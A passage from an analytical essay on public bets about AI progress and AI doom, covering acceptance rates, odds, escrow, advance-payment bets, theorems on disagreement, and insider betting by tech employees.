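| Gwern, 2017 | Four Long Bets predictions will fail | Even | $1,200 available in all | None reported; one predictor negotiated | No bet reported |
| Horvitz, 2018 | Ten predictions about AI | None known | None known | None by 2021 | No bet |
| Marcus to Musk, 2022 | No artificial general intelligence by 2029 | None agreed | $500,000 offered | None known | No bet |
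| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | Even | $500 a side | Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by 1 January 2030 | 3 to 1 in their favour | $500 against $1,500 | Nathan Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025 | The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | 5 to 1 in Remmelt's favour | $5,000 against $25,000 | Agreed before publication | Abramovitch asked for payment in 2026 |

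The Turing test bet may be decided soon. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus, whose combined forecast has stood at 85% in favour of the computer. If that is about right, even odds have turned out to be poor odds for Kapor.

Bigger stakes don't seem to explain which offers succeeded. Nobody took Marcus's $500,000 offer, while Barnett and Besiroglu offered $500 a bet and found two opponents, with more people waiting to bet.

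Whether an offer is part of an existing argument seems to matter more. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a particular post, and readers who had just been discussing it could accept in the comments. Kapor was answering Kurzweil, and Simon was answering Ehrlich. Horvitz's predictions and most of those on Long Bets had to wait for a stranger to find them and care enough to object. This fits the AI Bookie's record, in which all the full bets came from people someone had approached directly.

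But an ongoing argument is clearly not enough to produce a bet. Marcus disputed a public statement of Musk's at once, and Annan and Lindzen disagreed about something both had studied for years, yet neither dispute led to a bet. The other side probably also needs something to gain from the bet and some say in its terms. Barnett and Besiroglu gave readers a choice of two deadlines with different odds, and Simon let Ehrlich choose almost everything. This is a guess based on a few cases, and it could easily fail to fit others.

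### Offers that leave no trace

Four of the seven offers in the table found a taker, compared with one in eight on Long Bets. The main reason for the difference is probably how each set of cases was assembled.

The apparent success rate of public offers is inflated because people write about the bets they have made. Someone who offers a bet in a comment and gets no answer rarely publishes a post about it, and a later search is unlikely to turn up the comment. Remmelt and Abramovitch, for example, published the crash bet after they had agreed to it, so it was certain to count as an offer that found a taker. It is unclear how many people, if any, had turned Remmelt down before Abramovitch accepted.

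Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator have kept an open book of wagers on particle physics since 1980, and it contains about 35. That number is encouraging for one laboratory, but the book leaves out the challenges that colleagues declined, so it doesn't show what share of offers found a taker.

Press coverage also gives a misleading picture of public bets. In the best-known wager on Long Bets, Warren Buffett bet that an S&P 500 index fund would outperform hedge funds over ten years. Ted Seides of Protégé Partners took the other side and conceded in May 2017. When Gwern counted, the site's unfinished bets totaled $1,041,800, and this one accounted for $1 million of that. Gwern attributes the press coverage to Buffett's name and the size of the stake. Someone who knew about Long Bets only from the news would know about one of its roughly 236 entries and would have a badly mistaken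 idea of how the others had gone.

Publicity can also make people remember an offer that found no taker. People remember Marcus's offer because he addressed it to Musk, and an identical offer to an unknown engineer would have been forgotten. So the well-known cases may overstate or understate how often offers find takers, depending on who was involved, and collecting more of them wouldn't fix this.

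A registry avoids most of this because it keeps the unanswered predictions. That makes the Long Bets figure the best available, but it comes from people willing to pay $50 and accept even odds, so it may not carry over to a free offer on a forum. Long Bets is also incomplete, because a challenge that a predictor ignores would appear in neither its list of predictions nor its list of bets. Other people know about Gwern's four challenges only because he wrote about them.

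## Odds, stakes and delay: when accepting a bet pays

Ignoring an offer to bet can be reasonable even for someone who is wrong about the subject. Most bets between two people have a small expected gain, even by the bettors' own estimates, and a long wait or an unreliable opponent can easily cancel it.

### What each side expects to gain

Suppose Ingrid and Dev disagree about a less likely event. She gives it a 16% chance and he gives it 8%. They set the price at the midpoint, 12%, so in a $1,000 pot she stakes $120 and he stakes $880. Ingrid thinks she has a 16% chance of collecting the pot, so her side is worth $160 to her, $40 more than she pays. Dev thinks he has a 92% chance, so his side is worth $920 to him, also $40 more than he pays.

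In general, if the higher probability is *a* and the lower is *b*, a price halfway between them gives each side an expected gain of

½ × (*a* − *b*) × pot.

A different price would move some of the gain from one side to the other, but the total would still be the gap times the pot.

If Ingrid and Dev value their time at $50 an hour, 48 minutes of drafting terms would cancel out the $40 gain, and the AI Bookie's bettors spent months on theirs. If the drafting took Ingrid and Dev ten hours each, they would need a pot of more than $12,500 to come out ahead, and Dev would have to stake $11,000 of it. So the hope of profit can't explain most small public bets. The people who make them probably want the record or the publicity, or just enjoy betting.

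Larger stakes make the drafting worthwhile but bring in *risk aversion*. Losing $5,000 would hurt most people more than winning it would help them. Someone who has $10,000 and values every doubling of her wealth equally should want at least a 63% chance of winning before she stakes half of it at even odds. For a $100 stake, she needs barely more than 50%.

### Odds that leave room for both sides

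Long Bets requires even odds, which ruled out the dishwashing bet. The rule also excludes this one, because Ingrid and Dev both expect the event not to happen. Unless two people's estimates are very far apart, the rule will usually exclude a bet between them. If their estimates are ten points apart, and the pair is equally likely to sit anywhere on the scale from 0% to 100%, the estimates will fall on opposite sides of 50% only about one time in nine. At thirty points apart, they will do so only three times in seven.

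Bettors can sometimes get around the rule by changing the proposition. If Ingrid and Dev moved the dishwashing robot's deadline a year earlier, his estimate might drop below 50% while hers stayed above it. They could then bet at even odds, though on a slightly different question from the one they had been arguing about.

Bettors who are free to choose the odds have to agree on how to divide the gain, and this can also go badly. In spring 2025, before his crash bet with Abramovitch, Remmelt publicly offered a similar bet to anyone who would take it. He would pay $3,125 if there was no AI crash within about a year, and the challenger would pay him $25,000 if there was. He described the odds as 1 to 7, which imply a 12.5% chance of a crash, but the sums give 1 to 8, or 11.1%. Elsewhere he had guessed a 40% chance, though without precise criteria in mind, and said he would lower the figure once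 there were some.

At a 40% chance of a crash, Remmelt would have expected to gain $8,125. A challenger who thought the chance was 10% would have expected to gain about $310 while risking $25,000. When a reader asked why the odds were so poor, Remmelt answered, "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it." He had set the odds close to what he thought challengers believed, so they stood to gain very little. Odds close to his own belief would have shifted most of the expected gain to them.

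Other readers argued about whether this was sensible. One thought that such poor odds made Remmelt look optimistic about AI. Another replied that a bettor should ask for the best odds a challenger will accept, and was told that challengers go elsewhere if somebody offers them better odds. The bargaining argument seems right for two people who have already found each other. But an open offer has to interest strangers, and a stranger who sees almost no profit in it will probably not bother to negotiate.

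Abramovitch did negotiate, and in the final bet Remmelt's stake rose to $5,000 and the implied chance of a crash to 16.7%. Remmelt then thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800, a reasonably even split. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but said he was sticking to the bet.

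### What waiting costs

These figures don't account for what a bettor's money would have earned elsewhere while it was in escrow. Let *G* be the factor by which the money would have grown. At 7% a year, a common assumption for the stock market, *G* is about 1.14 after two years and 1.97 after ten.

If the escrow pays no interest, the wait multiplies each side's break-even probability by *G*. The two probabilities normally add up to 100%, so they now add up to *G*. The bet is therefore worth taking for both sides only if their estimates differ by more than *G* − 1, whatever the odds.

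For a two-year bet, that means more than 14 percentage points. Ingrid and Dev are 30 points apart on the dishwashing robot, so both could expect to gain from a bet, but not at the odds she offered. Staking $80 against $20, she would have to be almost 92% sure of winning, and she is only 90% sure, so she should withdraw her offer. At 3 to 1, she would need to be about 86% sure of winning and Dev about 29%, and both would expect to gain.

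If the stakes of an even bet are held in an interest-free escrow, the break-even probability is *G*/2. It reaches 98% for a bet that takes ten years to settle. If the bet takes eleven years, even someone certain to win would do better to invest the money.

Long Bets invests the pot, but the winner's charity receives only half of the income. If each side donates a stake *s*, the charity gets the two stakes plus half the growth on them, which comes to *s*(1 + *G*). A bettor who had invested *s* elsewhere for the same charity would have given it *sG*. So, for someone who values the other side's charity at nothing, the bet is worth making only if

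*p* > *G* / (1 + *G*).

Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, works through a ten-year bet of $1,000 a side on whether there will be talking horses. At a 7% annual return, the sceptic's charity receives about $2,967 if he wins. If he puts the $1,000 in a charitable investment account instead, the charity receives about $1,967 for certain. He therefore needs to be at least 1,967/2,967, or about 66%, sure of winning. The same calculation applies to his opponent, so both expect to gain only if the sceptic puts the chance of talking horses below about 34% and the believer puts it above about 66%, a gap of about 33 points.

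The table shows how quickly the requirement grows in an even bet when money elsewhere earns 7% a year.

| Length of bet | Break-even, escrow without interest | Gap needed | Break-even, Long Bets' rule | Gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 57% | 14 points | 53% | 7 points |
| 6 years | 75% | 50 points | 60% | 20 points |
| 10 years | 98% | 97 points | 66% | 33 points |
| 16 years | Impossible | None is enough | 75% | 49 points |

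Kaufman was surprised that an organisation that promotes long-term thinking would penalise long-term bets so heavily. His figures may understate the penalty, because they assume that the foundation's fund does as well as the stock market. Gwern guessed at a return of 3% a year after the foundation had taken its half. On that assumption, the break-even probability at ten years is 73%, and no bet longer than about 18 years can pay, which rules out the 27-year bet between Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test.

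Both calculations leave out what the other side would have done with its money. Suppose the sceptic thinks the believer's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own. If the believer would otherwise have spent the $1,000 on a holiday, the bet brings new money to charity, and the sceptic needs only a 33% chance of winning. If the believer would have invested the money and then given it to the same charity anyway, the sceptic needs a 99% chance, because the bet's main effect is to give half the growth to the foundation.

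Investing the whole pot and giving all of it to the winner brings the break-even probability of an even bet back to 50%. Kaufman writes in *Long Term Bets* that he has done this with a joint investment account. He suggests that a trusted friend could hold the money for a lower fee than the foundation's, which he puts at 41% of the final value over 30years, assuming a real return of 4% and inflation of 2%. Warren Buffett and Ted Seides also kept their stakes out of the foundation's fund. According to Gwern, the money went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares in Buffett's company.

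Hanson and an opponent also avoided the account. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, they set the stake at what $3,000 in a fund like the S&P 500 would be worth when the bet was decided. Neither has to give up any growth, but each has to trust the other to pay.

### Whether the loser pays

Without escrow, bettors can keep their money invested until the end, so waiting no longer raises the break-even probability. But the winner might not be paid. Suppose a bettor will certainly pay if she loses, and thinks that her opponent will pay with probability *q* if he loses. In an even bet she gains *s* with probability *pq* and loses *s* with probability 1 − *p*, so she should accept only if

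*p* > 1 / (1 + *q*).

At even odds, a bettor who is 90% sure that the other bettor will pay needs a 53% chance of being right to break even. If she is only 50% sure he will pay, she needs a 67% chance.

Long odds make the risk uneven. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), for example, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 in August 2026 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises by at least 15% within a year, by the end of 2033. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Under its terms, the bet is an honour commitment backed by reputation, with no escrow.

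If payment were certain, MacAskill's side would need to believe that such growth had more than a 20% chance, and Moll's side that it had less. If each side thought the other only 80% likely to pay, MacAskill's would need to put the chance above about 24%, and Moll's below 17%. The two sides would then have to disagree by about seven points. Online arguments can easily produce a gap that large, but requiring it still rules out some bets, and bettors with less reputation to lose would need a larger one. The terms limit the damage from any one default by splitting the total into three separate bets between named pairs.

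The loser of a bet needs to be able to pay in the circumstances that made them lose. Remmelt asked anyone who accepted his offer for proof of $25,000 in cash, and said a good salary and savings might be enough. But someone who bets against a crash may also work for an AI company and own shares in it. In a crash, they could lose their job and savings in the same month they owe Remmelt the money.

### When winning makes money worth less

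Someone who bets on human extinction can't profit at any odds. If Ingrid bets that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she loses money if she is wrong, and if she is right, there will be nobody to pay her and nothing for her to buy.

The problem is milder if people survive but money matters less. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to a bettor if she wins, compared with its value if she loses. The break-even probability of an even bet is then 1/(1 + *v*), the same formula as for non-payment with *v* in place of *q*. Someone who expects superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, may think a dollar will be worth a tenth as much to her once such an AI exists. To bet on superintelligence at even odds, she would have to be 91% sure of it.

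Readers raised this objection when Barnett and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. One added that the 2030 version tied up a challenger's money for eight years for a 33% return, less than an index fund would typically earn. That complaint would be serious, but only if the challenger has to hand over the stake at the start.

One person who accepted wasn't worried. He wrote that he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously, and that he was betting on "frightening progress" towards a transformation that would still lie ahead. This answers the worry well when the bet is on a milestone, such as a score on a mathematics test, that AI would pass while money still bought ordinary things. The bettors then have to agree that the milestone is relevant to the catastrophe.

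In principle, better odds can also make up for money that is worth less. Suppose a believer gives superintelligence a 50% chance by some date, a sceptic gives it 10%, and both agree that a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much. In a fair compromise, the sceptic would risk about $23 for every $1 from the believer. But if the sceptic expects the dollar to keep its value, he would need to be 96% sure of winning to accept those odds, and he is only 90% sure. So the two have to agree about the effects of superintelligence while disagreeing about its date, but people who disagree about one usually disagree about the other.

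Vasco Grilo encountered this when he offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would not resolve positively by the end of 2028. He listed conditions for the bet to be neutral for a challenger: an even chance of superintelligence by then, equal chances of payment whichever side won, and equally good uses for a donation in either case. A reader replied that money would be worth far less to him after superintelligence. The reader compared the offer to a bet on nuclear war in which the winner receives the money just after the government tells everyone to seek shelter.

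Grilo answered that people could still donate money to good effect, and that donors ought to spread their spending until a dollar did as much good in one situation as in another. The reader thought that charitable spending was far less efficient than that, and that most of the important decisions about AI safety would already have been made. He seems right that a donation for AI safety would do less good by then. How much less is a matter of opinion. Grilo offered to move the date to compensate, but the reader concluded that no such bet would be rational for both of them.

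Hanson's bet in *Bets on an Extreme Future* mostly avoids this difficulty. The bet is on which kind of advanced AI will control more computing power, one based on copies of human brains or one that is not. Either side would collect its winnings in a world with advanced AI, so a fall in the value of money would affect both about equally. Such a bet can settle disagreements about what kind of AI will come, but not about whether it will come soon.

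Money can also be worth more to a bettor if he wins, as it would have been to Remmelt after a crash. In 2025 Grilo bet $2,000 against $1,000 from the forecaster David Manheim that American unemployment in 2027 would stay below 8%. Manheim thought the odds were close to fair and wanted his pessimism on record. He also said the money would be worth more to him if he was right.

### Payment in advance

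If the winner of a bet would have no use for money afterwards, the other bettor can pay her in advance. Caplan (2017) describes such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 at the start. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if people are still walking around on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky dies, his debt passes to his main heir, provided that the heir inherits more than $200.

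Yudkowsky has the use of Caplan's $100 in the meantime and has to pay back $200 only if he is wrong. The idea is older than their bet. In the discussion of *Betting on bad futures*, someone concluded that people who expect the end of the world should borrow from people who don't.

The economist Scott Sumner immediately asked Caplan how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the result depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

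Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he had proposed their bet partly as a joke, to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of the world's survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view, so it would be a mistake to infer his estimate of the danger from it.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger version. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports and that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

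Grilo reckoned that the money would have grown by a factor of 1.20 after inflation in an index fund over the 3.67 years. Full repayment would double it, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment to arrive. His calculation leaves out extinction, which he thinks is a negligible risk. A higher estimate of that risk would hardly matter, because extinction would wipe out his index fund as well. So a lender who would otherwise have saved the money mostly shows that he trusts the borrower, and reveals very little about how likely he thinks extinction is.

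Colbourn's side of the bet depends more on his beliefs. If he values a euro today the same as a euro in 2028, he breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. That was roughly his own estimate, and Grilo thought Colbourn expected to lose a little. But Colbourn also thought money for PauseAI would do much more good in 2024 than in 2027, and he expected his investments to more than double if people survived.

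In the comments on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called it a bad bet for Colbourn. He estimated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere and repay about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn wouldn't have to repay that loan after an extinction either, so it beats the bet however pessimistic he is. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was. Another commenter thought it "slightly bad" when people accept a financial loss for publicity in what looks like a statement of belief. That objection is fair, and it also applies to most small bets, because their expected profits are so low.

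The later bets on this pattern have become much more expensive for the pessimist. All the repayments below rise with inflation.

| Bet | Paid at once | Owed if people survive | Wait | Approximate real interest per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 19% |

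The repayment is still double, but the wait is shorter. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says his new terms are much better for him, and argues that people who fear AI should also like them better, since AI has advanced faster than most expected. He writes that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan, so even a willing pair can take two years to agree on terms, or just to get in touch.

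Bettors can combine advance payment with an earlier milestone. Another forum user proposed that Grilo pay him $50,000 at once and receive $75,000 if AI could not do a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. The repayment included a 20% premium and interest of 4.5% a year. Grilo declined because the sum was a large share of his savings, he expected AI to automate most software engineering by then, and he thought stocks might return about 10% a year. At that rate his $50,000 would grow to about $84,000, so investing it in stocks would have been better even if he was certain to win the bet.

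Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. Since rates over 30 to 50 years are low, they conclude that either such AI is further off or the markets are badly wrong. Someone who is sure the markets are wrong would do better to borrow at those rates than to accept any bet Caplan has offered.

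### Securing the repayment

Payment in advance helps the pessimist by putting the whole counterparty risk on the optimist. Escrow can't remove that risk, because if Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less money to use before the end than if he had never bet. A pessimist who really expected to die might also spend everything. One commenter therefore doubted that he could accept such a bet in good faith, since it would be irrational for the pessimist to have any money left when the debt came due.

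Grilo thought Colbourn would pay, partly because Colbourn had wanted the money for a cause and not for himself, but strangers had less evidence that he would. Colbourn was willing to borrow up to $250,000 on these terms. He had advertised a similar offer on X for nearly a year and found only one taker, for about $30. After Grilo's post, several readers offered sums ranging from $1,000 to six figures, but Colbourn reported that guaranteeing repayment was proving difficult. An automated contract on a blockchain would need far more collateral than the debt, in case the price of the collateral fell. He had also considered offering his house as security, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the agreement.

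That advice is second-hand and concerns one arrangement, so it is weak evidence about private bets elsewhere. The forum user bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, drafted a gift agreement to improve the lender's chances of being repaid. He donated $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised him $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment was due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. He published the template because he thought doubts about enforcement were holding other people back, but he warned that it was no guarantee. The instalments probably help more than the wording, because a lender who doesn't receive the first payment learns that something is wrong 18 months before the second is due.

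### A chain of shorter bets

Barnett and Besiroglu tried to deal with the long wait without lending money. They offered challengers Besiroglu's procedure, in which the two sides would make "a series of repeated 2-year contracts" until the final date. Money would change hands every two years, and a bettor who stopped trusting the other could leave after losing at most one stake.

Their offer doesn't explain how to price each contract, which matters a lot. In the simplest version, each contract would cover only whether the event happened during its own two years. Suppose Ingrid's and Dev's original estimates of 16% and 8% apply to an eight-year period, with the risk spread evenly. Ingrid would then give the event about a 4.3% chance in each two-year contract, and Dev about 2.1%. With a $1,000 pot, each would expect to gain only about $11 per contract, and they would have to agree on terms four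 times. If they put the stakes in an escrow without interest, even the two-year wait would cost more than that.

They could instead settle each contract by how far some agreed forecast had moved. Ingrid could then collect while the event was still years away and the money was still useful to her. But she would be betting partly on what other forecasters will think in two years, so she could lose several contracts in a row before the event happened, even if she was right about it. Dev could also stop after any contract. If the news had begun to go her way, he would probably ask for new odds or not renew.

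## Reasons to decline a bet that looks favourable

An offer to bet is also evidence about the event, so a careful person may change their probability estimate on hearing it. The formula for a bettor's expected gain doesn't account for this, because it treats the probability as fixed.

### What an offer reveals

Suppose Dev thinks there is a 40% chance that a company will release a household robot before the summer. A stranger offers to bet him $100 at even odds that it will. By his estimate, Dev has a 60% chance of winning and would gain $20 on average, so the bet looks good.

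Then he wonders what sort of person makes such an offer. He guesses that 30% of them have inside knowledge and are right 90% of the time. The other 70% know no more than he does, so in their case the chance stays at 40%. Given the offer, the chance of a release is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

Dev would now win only 45% of the time and lose $10 on average, which is an example of adverse selection. The bet stops being worthwhile for him once insiders make up more than a fifth of the people who offer it.

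Dev could ask for better odds, but that may make the bet worse for him. People who are only guessing tend to drop out as the terms turn against them, while an insider still expects to profit. Suppose the stranger agrees to risk $150 against Dev's $100, and 60% of the people who would accept those terms are insiders. The release is then 70% likely, and Dev loses $25 on average. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) finds the same effect in a formal model, where a tiny improvement in the odds can leave a bettor worse off when there are only finitely many things an opponent might have learned.

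Dev's refusal is consistent with the LessWrong wiki's advice to either accept a bet or change one's belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, because he has changed his belief. But an observer would see only that he said 40% and then turned down even odds, and might wrongly conclude that he hadn't meant the 40%.

People who publish open offers face the same danger, because the readers who accept are likely to be those who have looked into the question most closely. Readers can gain this advantage without private information. Barnett looked closely at the MATH problems only after making his offer, and any reader could have done that before accepting it.

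### Two theorems about disagreement

Aumann (1976) took this reasoning much further in *Agreeing to Disagree*. A person's *priors* are the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. *Common knowledge* means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

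He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they share their estimates, both can work out that the tosses gave one head and one tail, so they move to one-half.

Working out the other person's evidence is harder if each may have tossed the coin several times. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail also arrives at two-thirds, so the other person can't tell from the figure how much evidence lies behind it. They then have to keep exchanging revised estimates, which Aumann's result implies will eventually match. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that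 person knows.

Aumann's theorem is about beliefs. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the argument to trades, including bets. They assume that:

- nobody in the group likes risk for its own sake;
- they have already made every trade that would benefit them all, given their initial beliefs;
- they agree about how to interpret any new information;
- when they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone finds it acceptable.

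Each person then learns something in private. Their estimates may now differ, but they still can't agree on a trade that anyone expects to gain from. If they all dislike risk, they don't trade at all. Their only reason to trade would be to get a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is a sign that the bet isn't favourable. Milgrom and Stokey note that a colleague called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

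One of their examples shows how the reasoning works. Ingrid and Dev consider betting a dollar each at even odds, with Ingrid backing the event. There are five possible situations, and both agree on these probabilities:

| Situation | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Situation 3 is the true one, but neither knows that. Ingrid knows only that the situation is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of the event at two-thirds. Dev knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance at one-third. Each expects to win two times in three, so they will bet if they think no further. The event actually has an even chance in situation 3.

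Ingrid and Dev need to think more than one step ahead. Ingrid can check that Dev would want to bet in either 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance. But she also has to consider what each of them would do in the other situations.

Dev can recognise situation 1, where the event is 80% likely, and would refuse to bet there. So if Ingrid knew only that she was in 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that she was in 2, where she would probably lose, and she would refuse too. Similarly, Dev should refuse when he knows only that he is in 4 or 5, because Ingrid would refuse in 5 and he would probably lose in 4. Ingrid, who knows that she is in 3 or 4, can therefore infer that Dev will accept only in 3. That makes the bet a coin toss, which she should decline if she dislikes risk even slightly.

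Few people reason this way when offered a casual bet. Even for markets, *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the argument assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form.

### Why people bet anyway

Every premise of these theorems can fail, and in arguments about AI most of them probably do. People start from different priors. One researcher may expect new technologies to arrive late because they usually have, while another extrapolates a curve. Aumann thought his result might be evidence against the view that rational people share a prior, since people who respect each other still "disagree heartily". But he also pointed out that they may discount each other's estimates because they suspect systematic bias.

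Milgrom and Stokey allow people to have different priors, but assume they have already made all the bets that those priors justify. Researchers who disagree about AI have made almost none of these bets. They also disagree about how to interpret new information. When a model's score on a mathematics test jumps, one researcher may conclude that its reasoning has improved, while another may conclude that the test was easy.

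Some people also bet for reasons besides expected profit. Remmelt wanted to have money if there was a crash. The theorem rules out this motive by assuming that people have already insured themselves. Others want publicity or enjoy betting.

The theorems allow for bets, but they suggest that a small disagreement may not be enough. In one of Morris's examples, two people start with different priors and each receives private news of equal quality. They will bet only if one person's prior odds on the event are more than four times the other's. If Ingrid's and Dev's figures for the dishwashing robot, 90% and 60%, were their priors, their odds would be 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, a sixfold difference, so they could bet. With priors of 16% and 8%, the difference is only about twofold and they would not bet at any price, even though the simple formula gave each of them an expected gain of $40 on a $1,000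 pot.

Even people whose priors are far enough apart to bet should be more cautious than the simple formula implies. Morris also works through a bet at even odds between two people with priors of 75% and 25%. Each would bet when more than 50% sure of winning if they ignored what the other's acceptance reveals, but should want to be at least 75% sure once they take it into account.

Morris concludes that a sensible person may have a range of odds at which they won't bet either way, simply because the other side might know more. This is a reasonable answer to Tabarrok's demand that Nate Silver accept either side of a bet at his published odds, since the person choosing the side may know something Silver doesn't.

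### Inside knowledge about AI

In AI, the other side of a bet could quite often know more. Companies test their models before announcing them, so some of their staff may know a result for weeks or months while outsiders are still arguing about it. When Barnett and Besiroglu published their offer, Google's Minerva model was a few months from its large jump on MATH, and people working on it might already have had a good idea of how it would do. There is no sign that either of the two people who accepted the offer had such information, but Barnett and Besiroglu could not have ruled it out in advance.

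The best-documented case of alleged insider betting at a technology company involves a Google engineer. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, reports that American prosecutors charged him over bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade on future events using cryptocurrency. The prosecutors allege that he used internal data to bet on who would be Google's most-searched person of 2025. He chose a singer whose chances most traders had put near zero, according to the prosecutors, so betting against the singer probably looked favourable to those traders.

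Google said that he had used a tool available to all its employees. If so, any employee could have been an insider. Some other traders drew the right conclusion from his bets. Allyn describes chat forum users who noticed the account's large positions and recommended copying them.

OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), a financial analytics firm flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events connected with the company. Thirteen new accounts together bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who was behind the accounts.

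These trades were anonymous. A bet between named people is safer because Dev can ask the stranger where she works and why she is so confident. He can also favour questions with distant deadlines, since an employee may know what her company will release in March but can hardly know what the field will achieve by 2032. But waiting also costs the most on those bets.

Employers' rules may reduce the danger, but they also keep some of the best-informed people from betting. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that company policy forbids using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports a similar restriction at Apple. OpenAI's wording might allow a bet without money, like those in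 the AI Bookie column, but a cautious employee would probably still decline because she couldn't easily prove that she hadn't used confidential information.

### Being wrong in public

The AI Bookie's editors thought that a 50% chance of public "shaming" put researchers off. The figure is correct as an average, because every settled bet has one winner and one loser, but an individual bettor may expect something very different. In the dishwasher bet, Ingrid thought she had a 10% chance of losing, and Dev thought he had a 60% chance. The bet was sensible for Dev at 4 to 1, but he thought he would probably be publicly wrong. Observers who remember only who won would give him no credit for taking good odds.

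The column's bets seem to have had no odds, so a researcher had little reason to take a side she thought would probably lose. Each bettor would normally have put their own chance of losing below 50%, and a researcher with a strong belief would have put it far lower. The editors' figure fits someone who gives her opponent's judgment as much weight as her own, roughly as Aumann's theorem implies she should.

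It is harder to tell whether losers suffer much. Barnett, Yudkowsky and Ellsaesser all lost public bets, and the accounts of those bets don't describe any damage to their careers. But people who badly fear embarrassment don't make public bets, so the experience of those who do is weak evidence of what would happen to others. Several of these bettors also belonged to circles that admire people for betting and for admitting mistakes, and an academic's colleagues may be less forgiving.

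People can remember a famous loss for decades. Researchers were still recalculating Ehrlich's bet with Simon more than thirty years after it ended, and they would not have been discussing his mistake if he had ignored Simon's offer.

Ignoring an offer usually has no consequences. If the offer is open to everyone, nobody can be singled out for declining it. Even Musk, whom Marcus challenged by name for $500,000, does not seem to have suffered visibly for his silence. So a fairly small fear of embarrassment can be enough to make someone decline. Suppose a researcher is 70% sure of winning an even bet of $100. Her expected gain is $40, and she has a 30% chance of losing. If she would pay more than about $133 to avoid being wrong in public, she should decline, unless she also expects winning to improve her reputation.

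The editors were therefore probably right that reputation matters, though the 50% figure isn't the best argument for it. A researcher who thinks she has only a 10% chance of losing may still refuse the bet, because refusing removes that risk.

### Time and credit

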